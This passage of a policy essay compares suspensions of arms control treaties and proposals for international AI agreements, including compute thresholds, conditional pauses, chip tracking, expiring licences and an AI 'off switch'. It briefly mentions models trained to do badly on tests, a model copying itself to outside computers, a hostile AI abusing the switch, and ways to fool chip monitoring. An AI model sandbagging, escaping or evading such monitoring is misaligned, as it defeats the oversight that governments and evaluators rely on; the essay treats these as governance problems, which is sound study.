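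Russia's argument about changed circumstances is weaker. Russia pointed to the treaty's preamble, which refers to mutual trust, and said that American hostility over Ukraine had destroyed the basis of the agreement. Under Article 62, the change must radically transform the obligations that a party still has to perform. Gottemoeller and Brown argue that military aid to Ukraine did not transform them, and Russia's promise to keep the limits supports their argument. Article 62 also prevents a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation owed to another party, and the crisis in relations followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which violated the UN Charter.

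Russia's suspension took effect a week after Putin announced it, although Article 65 normally requires a three-month wait. The article makes an exception for special urgency, but that exception is hard to reconcile with Russia's position that the most important limits could stay in place.

The same law gave the United States a good case for suspending the treaty. Inspections were essential to the treaty's purpose, and Russia had refused them for six months before it claimed any right to suspend. Washington instead chose countermeasures, which must be proportionate and aim to bring the other state back into compliance. Johnson considers the American measures arguably legal. They were also largely reversible, because the State Department could reissue a visa or resume notifications at any time, although it could not make old data useful again. The American legal position was much stronger than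 the Russian one, but the treaty's forum for disputes was the commission that Russia refused to attend.

### What they could see without inspectors

The end of inspections mattered most for counting warheads. Satellites can show missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Building new launchers is slow and hard to hide, but both countries have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more. Adding warheads to those missiles would therefore be the quickest way to exceed the limits and the hardest to detect.

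Russia's last declaration listed 1,549 deployed warheads as of 1 September 2022, one below the limit. The United States had 1,419 six months later. American analysts therefore had to judge Russia's compliance when a single extra missile could have put it over the limit. They concluded that Russia probably did not exceed the warhead limit in 2023. They thought it might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of 2024, but they had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale violation.

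Parsie cites the critic Matthew Costlow, who found even the assessment for 2023 hard to believe, because Russia had been close to the limit and had since deployed more missiles that can carry several warheads. But a violation of a few warheads would have made little military difference. The State Department did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security, and it accepted that inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. Satellites could probably still reveal a build-up large enough to change the balance, but they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads.

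Russia lost the same kind of information about American missiles. It could read the totals the United States published in May 2023 but had no inspectors to check them.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected each other's bases. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, limits for two blocs no longer made sense, so at a summit in 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit.

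Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007. It stopped sending data and accepting inspections, and it no longer considered itself bound by the limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal with 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension, and NATO responded that suspension was "not available" to Russia. Russia's legal case was poor. One of its main complaints was that NATO members had not ratified the adapted treaty, but refusing to ratify a new agreement does not breach the old one.

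For nearly four years, NATO members continued to send Russia their data and to request inspections, which Russia refused. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped carrying out the treaty with Russia but kept applying it with the other parties. Russia no longer received information without giving any, but it did not return to the treaty. In March 2015 it also stopped attending the treaty's consultative group.

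Russia finally withdrew on 7 November 2023. The same day, the NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it for as long as necessary. They had a better legal basis than Russia did in 2007, because the treaty was meant to balance forces across Europe and the largest military power there had left. But they did not set a date or condition for resuming it.

### Ukraine and the mine ban

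Ukraine's declaration of July 2025 raises a further problem, because the mine ban expressly restricts leaving during a war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point stays bound until the conflict ends. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which were at peace, gave notice in the summer of 2025 and had all left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine could not leave this way because it was fighting Russia.

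Critics object that the suspension would let Ukraine do what Article 20 forbids. In Ukraine's favour, the article mentions only withdrawal, and Ukraine would remain a party. But suspension would have the same effect on the battlefield as withdrawal, since Ukraine could lay mines during a war in which the drafters meant the ban to apply.

Article 20 also weakens Ukraine's claim of an unforeseen change of circumstances, because the parties foresaw war and wrote a rule for it. Ukraine could reply that nobody expected an invasion on this scale by a neighbour outside the treaty. That is a strong military argument for using mines, but Article 20 makes no exception for large wars or for victims of aggression. The other parties concluded in December 2025 that the convention does not allow suspension, and their conclusion is therefore persuasive.

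Ukraine would also find it harder to return to compliance than Russia would have under New START. Russia could have resumed inspections by letting inspectors back into its sites, while Ukraine would have to find and clear every mine it had laid during the suspension, as well as those laid by Russia.

### Why none of the treaties resumed

None of the suspensions had a date or a clear condition for ending. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia could reverse its decision on New START if Washington showed "political will" and made honest efforts to de-escalate. Putin also demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and the United Kingdom in arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia’s participation in New START treaty* (2023) reports that the suspension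 law let the Russian president decide whether to return. No American concession would therefore have obliged Russia to resume. The American condition was much clearer but required Russia to move first, by admitting inspectors, sending its data and attending the commission.

An end date alone would not have been enough to restart inspections. The pandemic pause came up for renewal, and the United States let it end in June 2022, but Russia still kept the inspectors out. Russia also did not resume inspections in March 2025, when the United States partly met Putin's conditions by briefly suspending military aid to Ukraine.

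Lost routines made a return more difficult, but they do not explain why Russia refused to return. American analysts had used each notification to update Russia's previous declaration. After 2023 they would have needed a complete new declaration, with no record of how Russia's forces had changed in between. The United States had also cancelled Russian inspectors' visas and their aircraft's standing clearances. These problems would have taken months to solve, not years. In Iraq, inspections restarted 19 days after Resolution 1441, almost four years after the last ones, and Russia and the United States had far more experience of inspecting each other.

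Political causes explain more than the drafting does. New START's commission could discuss how to cover a missile during an inspection, but it could not end the war in Ukraine. The conventional forces treaty had no procedure that could remove Russian troops from Moldova or settle the dispute over NATO's enlargement. Bugos quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, who wrote that New START "is suspended because relations are bad". On this view, better drafting would have helped only a little, though it might have saved some of the verification. Zisette's post for the Fordham International Law Journal proposes that future treaties keep at least basic inspections and data exchanges going during a dispute. A government that wants to use inspections as leverage will resist such a rule, but if the treaty included one, the government would have to break it to stop inspections and could not simply claim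 to have suspended everything.

Russia also had little to gain by returning. While New START was suspended, the United States stayed within limits that Russia valued, and Russia no longer had to admit American inspectors. American countermeasures removed some of Russia's benefits but left the limits in place. The United States could have threatened to exceed the limits, but that would have risked the part of the treaty it most wanted to save.

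### Whether suspension saved the limits

Suspending New START was arguably better than withdrawing from it. If Russia had given notice of withdrawal on 28 February 2023, the treaty would have ended three months later. Because Russia suspended it instead, the treaty lasted until February 2026, and both countries broadly kept to its limits. The Hoover Institution article, written soon after Putin's announcement, describes the survival of legal limits on the two arsenals as welcome.

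It is less clear that the treaty's survival kept the limits in place. Russia later described its restraint as voluntary, and it could have promised the same restraint after withdrawing. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union largely observed SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that never entered into force. The United States announced in 1986 that it would no longer be bound by the SALT II limits, and then exceeded them only slightly. The apparent restraint since New START expired also suggests that neither Russia nor the United States was in a hurry to deploy more warheads.

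The treaty's survival probably mattered more in Washington than in Moscow. After the suspension, Republican senators introduced a bill calling for US withdrawal, and a Russian withdrawal would have strengthened their argument. While the treaty was in force, the Biden administration could defend the limits as a legal obligation instead of a favour to Russia. Suspension therefore probably helped to preserve the limits, though by less than the 32 extra months suggest.

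The European treaty gives this argument less support. Russia did not consider itself bound by the limits after 2007, so suspension preserved no legal restraint that it recognised. The other parties went on inspecting each other, but they could have done so even if Russia had left. Russia's continued membership let it stay in the consultative group, but talks there produced no agreement before it walked out.

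Ukraine, by contrast, had a reason to suspend the mine ban treaty rather than withdraw from it. If it had given notice of withdrawal, the ban would have continued to bind it until the end of the war, while a valid suspension would have let it use mines immediately.

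## AI agreements with limits that would apply only later

No AI treaty has progressed far enough for a state to suspend it. The first legally binding one, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is not in force. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Albania became the convention's 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the signatories, but not China. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention.

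The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three members and one other signatory still have to ratify. If they all ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. Until then it binds nobody, although Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires limited restraint from the signatories. Even in force, it would not limit how powerful an AI system may be, and would only require each party to consider for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban.

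Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a political declaration, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use, but no event would oblige a company to use these mechanisms. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026).

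China and the United States did not sign. In September 2026 Washington announced a separate AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel lets one government warn or question the other, but neither has announced a limit that a warning would activate. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact has no agreed text yet, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs American and Chinese support.

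Governments have therefore not yet accepted any international AI limit that a later event would trigger. Researchers have proposed such limits.

### A pause that depends on a safety test

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would be in force from the start but would leave most AI development alone. It would cover a model once training used more than a set amount of computation, and development would have to stop only if tests then showed an unacceptable risk.

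The first step relies on a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and regulators can count computation more easily than they can measure danger. The threshold only selects models for testing. Under the proposal, AI safety institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. These are the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom.

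This is a lot of discretion, given that the earlier treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*, an outline of a different draft treaty. A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would cover far more models.

Above the threshold, public testers would examine the model at intervals during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. They would measure dangerous capabilities and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level.

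If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk from malicious use, malfunction or loss of human control, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. Ideally, this would apply to military models as well as civilian ones.

The proposal's main weakness is that each country would probably judge its own models. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, and would have to accept each other's results. The United States and China would then each run these tests on their own models, and a government that wanted its leading developer to continue could put pressure on an institute whose budget it controls. When the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

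The wording also doesn't say what happens if the institutes are undecided. They "should be convinced" that a model is acceptable, but a pause follows only if they determine that it is not. Many models could leave testers undecided, since small changes in how they phrase a question can change the result considerably, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Some researchers in the review would make developers prove safety, while another would look for tests dramatic enough to persuade politicians of a danger. The treaty would have to include a rule for models that have been shown to be neither safe nor dangerous, because that rule could decide more cases than the threshold does.

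### A ban that two governments would control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training above a fixed limit even if no test had gone wrong. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe.

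| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, even if the model is older than the treaty |

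Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would need about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow. The limits would therefore restrict AI training as soon as the treaty applied. They are not already in force only because, as Scher and colleagues admit, governments are not yet willing to accept them.

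The draft comes with a possible route in six stages. In the first, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, start tracking AI hardware at home and fund research on verification. In the second, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information on their most consequential systems every year and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. The fifth stage covers solving the safety problems, and the sixth covers building superintelligence. The incident channel announced in 2026 looks like a small part of the second stage.

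However, no event would trigger an obligation for either country to move from one stage to the next, so a government could only exchange information for twenty years without breaking a promise. Scher and colleagues call the route a hypothetical scenario.

An Executive Council would control the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first, deciding by consensus. They could amend the treaty for all parties, while the others could only recommend changes. A technical body under the Council could propose new thresholds, and its director-general could change one immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such an emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either country could end it by withholding approval.

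The consensus rule would make the treaty's thresholds hard to raise or lower. Scher and colleagues present the rule as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty, but the thresholds would probably have to be lowered as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years developers could use 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level of capability that now takes 243 times as much. The draft also tries to slow this progress by restricting research, but research is harder to police than data centres.

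The veto would also weaken the power to pause a run. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities in an approved run, the technical body could order a halt, but either Council member could veto the order. One country could therefore keep a medium-sized run going, even though both would have to agree to start it. It would be safer to let the order stand until both agreed to lift it, much like the reverse veto in the Iran deal.

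### When a limit should loosen

Most of these proposals treat limits as temporary, but they cover how the limits would end in much less detail. Finke (2026) addresses this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assuming that NATO members and China have signed an agreement capping training computation. A relaxation condition is one that raises the cap once it is met. Finke expects a series of increases and treats a condition that ends the whole agreement as a special case.

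Finke judges each condition by four criteria: whether it captures the true level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it (accuracy); whether everyone can tell that it has been met (verifiability); whether a state whose assessment changes has a plausible way out (preservation of sovereignty); and whether similar terms have worked in earlier treaties (precedent). Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably put sovereignty first.

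No condition rates well on every criterion. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it is not tied to the level of risk. Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition Finke rates high on accuracy, but it has little precedent and experts do not agree on how to measure it. Finke also rates an absence of AI incidents high on verifiability. That rating seems too high, because Finke notes that harm can be hard to attribute to an AI system rather than its user. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so a condition requiring none at all might never be met, and the parties would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count.

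Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Most have expiry dates or rules for withdrawal, and New START had both. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have to devise their own test of whether it had succeeded, with little precedent in arms control.

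Finke recommends a cap that would apply at once for five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This would give the experts time to learn, but an impatient government would have little reason to compromise in the fifth year, because it could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. Keeping the cap until the parties agreed on conditions would remove that incentive, but it would let a cautious government, or one that was behind, hold the others back indefinitely. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide, which would help only if the group did not include the government that was holding out.

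A state could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that is far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The signatories would want to be free of the cap before that country caught up. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took around four months, so Finke allows the same time for withdrawal. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

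Scher and colleagues would require twelve months, because they worry more about the country that leaves. That country would have to spend the year, under supervision, removing its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently inoperable. Finke's four-month period protects a signatory from an outsider, but a signatory that already had the chips could use that time to prepare its own training run. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Signatories would also have less need for a quick exit if they could reliably see new data centres being built.

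### Comparing the triggers

The incentives to cheat depend on whether a trigger imposes a limit or lifts one. If an incident would lead to a pause, a developer has a reason to hide it. A developer also has a reason to hide incidents if two years without any would end a pause, and in that case somebody who wants the pause to continue has a reason to cause an incident.

| Trigger | Who decides | Who can block it | How to game it |
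|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The developer counts; inspectors check | A government that hides chips or records | Split a run between sites, stop just below the line or use more efficient methods |
| Measured capability | Testers with access to the model | The developer or its government, by restricting access or disputing the method | Use prompts that bring out poor results, or train the model to do badly on the test |
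| An incident | Whoever investigates | The government that holds the evidence | Conceal an incident, or stage one |
| An expert finding | A council or safety institute | Governments, through appointments and budgets | Choose sympathetic experts, or fund research that favours one answer |
| A vote | The member governments | Any state with a veto, or enough abstainers | Delay, or trade the vote for an unrelated concession |

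Training computation is the best trigger for testing, because inspectors can apply it before a model exists. It is a poor basis for declaring a model dangerous, since two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly. Capability is closer to what governments fear, but nobody can measure it until the developer has done much of the training. An incident would persuade more politicians than a test score would, but it would come too late as a trigger if the first serious incident caused irreversible harm.

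A vote is the weakest way to start a pause, because a government with a veto knows in advance that it can block the pause. A test score or an incident could trigger a pause that the government did not expect. Votes are better suited to ending a pause, because the limit stays in place while the governments argue. The best combination is probably a compute threshold that makes testing compulsory, a test result that starts a short pause automatically, and a vote to lift the pause early.

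### A disputed test

In a hypothetical case, states A and B lead in AI and have agreed to pause any model that can carry out at least half of a set of AI research tasks without help. A company in A is training a model and needs another 30 days to finish. Testers from both countries give the model 40 tasks, and it completes 23, or 57.5 percent. The government of A objects that the testers' prompts contained hints. A's institute repeats the test with plainer prompts, and the model completes 18 tasks, or 45 percent.

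Both governments could be sincere. With only 40 tasks, chance could shift either score by about 15 percentage points, so neither result proves whether the model is above or below the threshold. A test with 200 tasks would reduce that margin to about 7 points but take three weeks to run.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the outcome would depend largely on whose finding counted. Training would continue if A's institute had the final word on A's models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if the run was small enough to be lawful, the technical body could order a pause, but A could veto it. B could demand an explanation, which A would have to give within five days, and then take the matter to a Council, where A could block any finding against itself. B's most effective response would be to refuse consent for A's next run, but the current run would be over by then.

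If training continues during the three weeks of retesting, the model will be nearly finished when the result arrives. If training stops, the company's expensive hardware will sit idle, and A may suspect that B mainly wanted to slow down a rival. The harm from a delay is easier to repair than the harm from a dangerous model, so training should stay paused until the second result. To limit abuse, only a joint test should be able to start the pause, not a complaint by B, and the pause should end automatically after, say, 30 days unless the larger test confirms the first.

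State A could still refuse to stop. Unless other states could halt the chips by technical means, they would have to rely on sanctions or other pressure. But A would be openly breaking a rule it had accepted, and it could not present its refusal as a normal use of its veto.

### Whether to agree before the stakes are known

Supporters of early agreement can argue that governments accept a rule more easily while they do not know whom it will hurt. Today nobody knows which company will first build a model that fails a test. Once a company does, its government will know how much a pause would set it back and which rival would benefit. The snapback on Iran gives this argument some support, since Russia and China accepted the procedure in 2015 but fought it bitterly in 2025.

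The uncertainty is smaller for AI, however. The United States and China already know they lead, and Finke cites an estimate that American models have been about seven months ahead on average. A cap would take away the leader's advantage and might suit the country behind. Early agreement probably makes it easier to bargain over details such as the test and who runs it, but both countries would still know which of them has more to lose.

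Drafting early also lets negotiators act quickly once governments are willing. MIRI argues that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", perhaps because of a near miss. A first agreement without limits can lead to a second one with them, as happened with ozone. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mostly committed states to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for negotiators to copy this sequence directly, and would start with the restrictions and decide later on the conditions for lifting them.

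The strongest objection is that a government gives up little by promising to accept a limit years later. It can sign, take credit for acting and resist stricter measures on the grounds that a treaty already exists. It may expect a different government to be in office when the limit applies, or plan to withdraw before then. The Council of Europe's convention contains no such limit, and more than two years after it opened for signature, only one party has ratified it. An AI agreement that took as long to enter into force could easily take effect after the models it was meant to prevent had been built. Burnham said in November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Provisional application would allow limits to start sooner, but a state could end it almost as quickly.

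A known starting date may also provoke a rush. Developers would have an incentive to finish their largest training runs and buy chips before the limit applied. Finke describes a similar problem at the end of a cap, when developers who expect it to expire prepare to expand as soon as it does. A rush beforehand is worse because the models it produces remain. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no treaty can recall them. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict further training of older models but not their use.

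They also reject waiting for a dangerous capability to appear. Nobody can reliably predict when one will, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive inspections. This is a good argument against a treaty whose first duties begin only when a model fails a test, but it is less persuasive against the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require testing during training. A sudden jump between two tests could still defeat that treaty.

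A delayed limit is worth signing only if some duties begin immediately. Developers could report large training runs and give testers access from the day of signature, even if no pause could take effect for a year. To discourage developers from rushing to finish models before the limit takes effect, the treaty could apply it to any model whose training began after signature. A government that rejected even these early duties would be unlikely to accept the limit later.

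## Keeping the means to halt AI development ready

A government that agrees to pause an AI model must be able to stop the chips that run it, and other governments must be able to check that it has. Some of the equipment for this would take years to develop, but a failed safety test could require a pause the same day. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore propose building an "off switch" for AI before anyone decides to use it.

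The "off switch" proposed by Barnett and Scher of MIRI is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development and use throughout the world, for decades if necessary. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would control it. Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt, but they argue that governments that disagree should build the switch anyway, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. The monitoring would have those uses, but a government that never expects to want a long halt has less reason to build the rest of the switch. It may also suspect that the switch's supporters will press for its use once it exists.

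### How the switch would work

The switch could have several levels. A low one might stop a single training run for a week, and a high one might stop all work on the most advanced models for years.

Barnett and Scher divide a full halt into three stages. Governments would first contain any immediate danger, such as a model that had copied itself to outside computers. They would then pause development for months or years to gain time. Finally, they would impose a moratorium of years or decades while researchers learned how to build AI systems safely. If governments acted before an emergency, they could skip the first stage.

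The smallest useful halt mechanism might cover only the United States, which could halt first and use its lead to negotiate with China. That lead is estimated at about seven months, which is too short to invent the equipment for checking a wider halt. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that one of the more promising devices could take up to two years to design and test before anyone fitted it to a chip.

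Much of the off switch still has to be designed. Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, including who should control the switch and when they should use it. Responding to a false alarm could leave expensive data centres idle, but if the decision comes too late, a model might already have escaped. They also ask which parts need to exist well in advance. The UN inspectors for Iraq faced a similar choice and trained people early but put off the helicopter contracts.

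| Part | Usable in 2026 | Partly working or close to it | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Counting chips on site, if the host agrees | Chips that report their own location | An international register |
| Checks on what chips are doing | Interviews, whistleblowers and company records | Protected computing on existing chips; limits on data links | A data centre that rival states both trust; tamper-proof monitors on chips |
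| Inspectors | National testers; evaluators inside some companies | None | An international inspectorate |
| Secure channels | A US-China hotline for AI incidents | None | Agreed steps for acting on a warning |
| Legal powers | US export controls | Voluntary US review before release | A power to block training; an international order to halt |
| Rehearsals | Companies' tests of their own systems | None | Joint exercises between governments |

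### Finding the chips

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

Inspectors could start with a low-tech register of AI chips. Each government would declare its chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres to count them and install cameras to detect any removals. Inspectors would add new chips to the register as factories produced them. This method needs no new technology, but governments would have to open their data centres to inspectors. The register might never include chips that were smuggled before it began, and some AI chips may be in military facilities that no government wants to show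 to foreigners.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the servers would time the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

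This method doesn't require visits, and it reveals only a rough location. Its weakness is that someone who extracted the key could install it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The register would not show whether a chip is training a banned model or answering customers' questions, so a data centre could also keep a record of every job. Inspectors would check enough of the record to prove that too little computing time was left over for a banned run.

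To rule out a banned training run at a large data centre, inspectors would have to check nearly all of its computing. A run that reaches the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 5,000 of these chips supplies 3.6 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of them. If ten such sites could work together, the figure would rise above 99 percent.

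Inspectors could check a record by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The inspected state would fear for its secrets if the jobs were rerun on a rival's computers, and the rival would not trust results from the inspected state's computers. They would need a data centre that neither could secretly control, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could instead infer the type of job from outside signs such as power use, but a well-resourced state could probably disguise these.

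A cheaper method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer questions, since a page of text takes only a few kilobytes, but it would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Better methods of training over slow links would make the limit less effective.

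They also describe FlexHEG, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips the chip communicates with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The device might take up to two years to develop, and engineers could then add it to chips already in use.

Two governments could test a model in a protected area of a chip that runs only code both have approved and hides each government's data from the other. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature. However, the protection may not withstand an attack by a major state, and even a perfectly secure test would reveal little if its questions were poor.

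Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. Some may have advanced since, but no international agreement on AI relies on any of them yet. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, and both could reveal a secret project that doesn't show up in the chip records. Both depend on people feeling free to talk, and UN inspectors in Iraq had trouble because people often did not.

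### People, channels, powers and practice

No international body employs AI inspectors, and Barnett and Scher ask whether governments would need to create a new body similar to the IAEA. The people with the most relevant experience work for national AI safety institutes or as outside evaluators inside companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with such "embedded evaluators". They are meant to have access similar to an employee's, so they can learn a great deal about how a developer works. But Anthropic admits them voluntarily, and the experience would not by itself prepare them to search a foreign data centre for undeclared chips.

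Amodei also welcomes the incident hotline between Washington and Beijing, but the two governments would still need to agree on what to do after a warning. Barnett and Scher suggest that an alarm from a first monitor should lead to a slower, more reliable check, such as a visit by inspectors or a search of computer logs. They also want officials to get to know their counterparts before a crisis.

In 2025 Barnett and Scher asked whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development "tomorrow" would have the legal power to do so. They noted that American developers use foreign subsidiaries and contractors, which could complicate even a domestic halt. The US government tested part of this legal question on Anthropic in June 2026.

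Finally, the people who would carry out a halt have to practise it. Barnett and Scher propose war games to work out how the switch should operate, and joint exercises between national cyber defence bodies. The nuclear test ban's inspectors have held three large field exercises, but no government has announced a joint exercise with a rival in halting AI. A war game could show whether officials know whom to call, but participants would at some point have to shut down a real data centre to find out whether the chips would stop.

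### Licences that run out

Some researchers have proposed AI chips that would run only while they held a valid licence, a short digital message signed with the licensing body's secret key. The body could halt a chip by refusing to renew its licence. It could also revoke a licence early, but the owner might block the cancellation message by disconnecting the chip. Disconnecting the chip would not stop the licence from expiring, provided the chip has a reliable clock.

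The licence would have to be short because, at the rate in the draft treaty, about 390 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a single 30-day licence, and 5,000 could do it in 56 hours. Regulators could instead license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would need a new licence. With either method, shorter licences would make a halt faster, but they would also make a fault at the licensing body more disruptive, since hospitals and banks may depend on the same chips.

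The licensing body's key is valuable, so several holders could share it. If there are *n* holders and *k* of them must sign each renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can cause a halt by refusing. With five holders and three required signatures, any three can keep the chips running or stop them. If the United States and China were the only holders and both had to sign, either could stop the chips alone. This resembles the reverse veto in the Iran deal.

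If each licence covered particular chips, one government could blackmail the other by threatening to refuse renewal only for the other's chips. A single renewal for every chip in both countries would make this harder, because a government that refused would shut down its own data centres too. This arrangement would still favour the country that depended less on AI.

None of this works on chips that lack the necessary hardware. A secure processor like the one Scher and Thiergart describe could probably enforce a licence, but owners would have to let somebody install it. A government planning to cheat would hold back some of its chips, so a register would still be necessary even with licences.

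### Sabotage, coercion and secrets

A system that can stop every advanced chip is an obvious target. Hackers could use it to shut down a country's data centres, and Barnett and Scher mention that a hostile AI could use it against other AI systems. Shared keys would make such an attack harder, but they would also make it harder to halt AI development in a real emergency. Barnett and Scher also want several independent ways to switch off a data centre, which would make halting easier but give attackers more routes. It would help if most halts were easy to reverse, because a company can recover from a day without its chips faster than from having them destroyed by their enclosure.

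Governments may also fear coercion by whoever controls the switch. Barnett and Scher accept that an authoritarian government or group could abuse it, but they argue that a treaty with equal duties for all is safer than a race in which the United States builds superintelligence and imposes its terms on others. They are probably right, but a smaller country might instead compare the switch with keeping control of its own chips. If the United States and China held the only keys, that country would be giving up this control in return for a promise.

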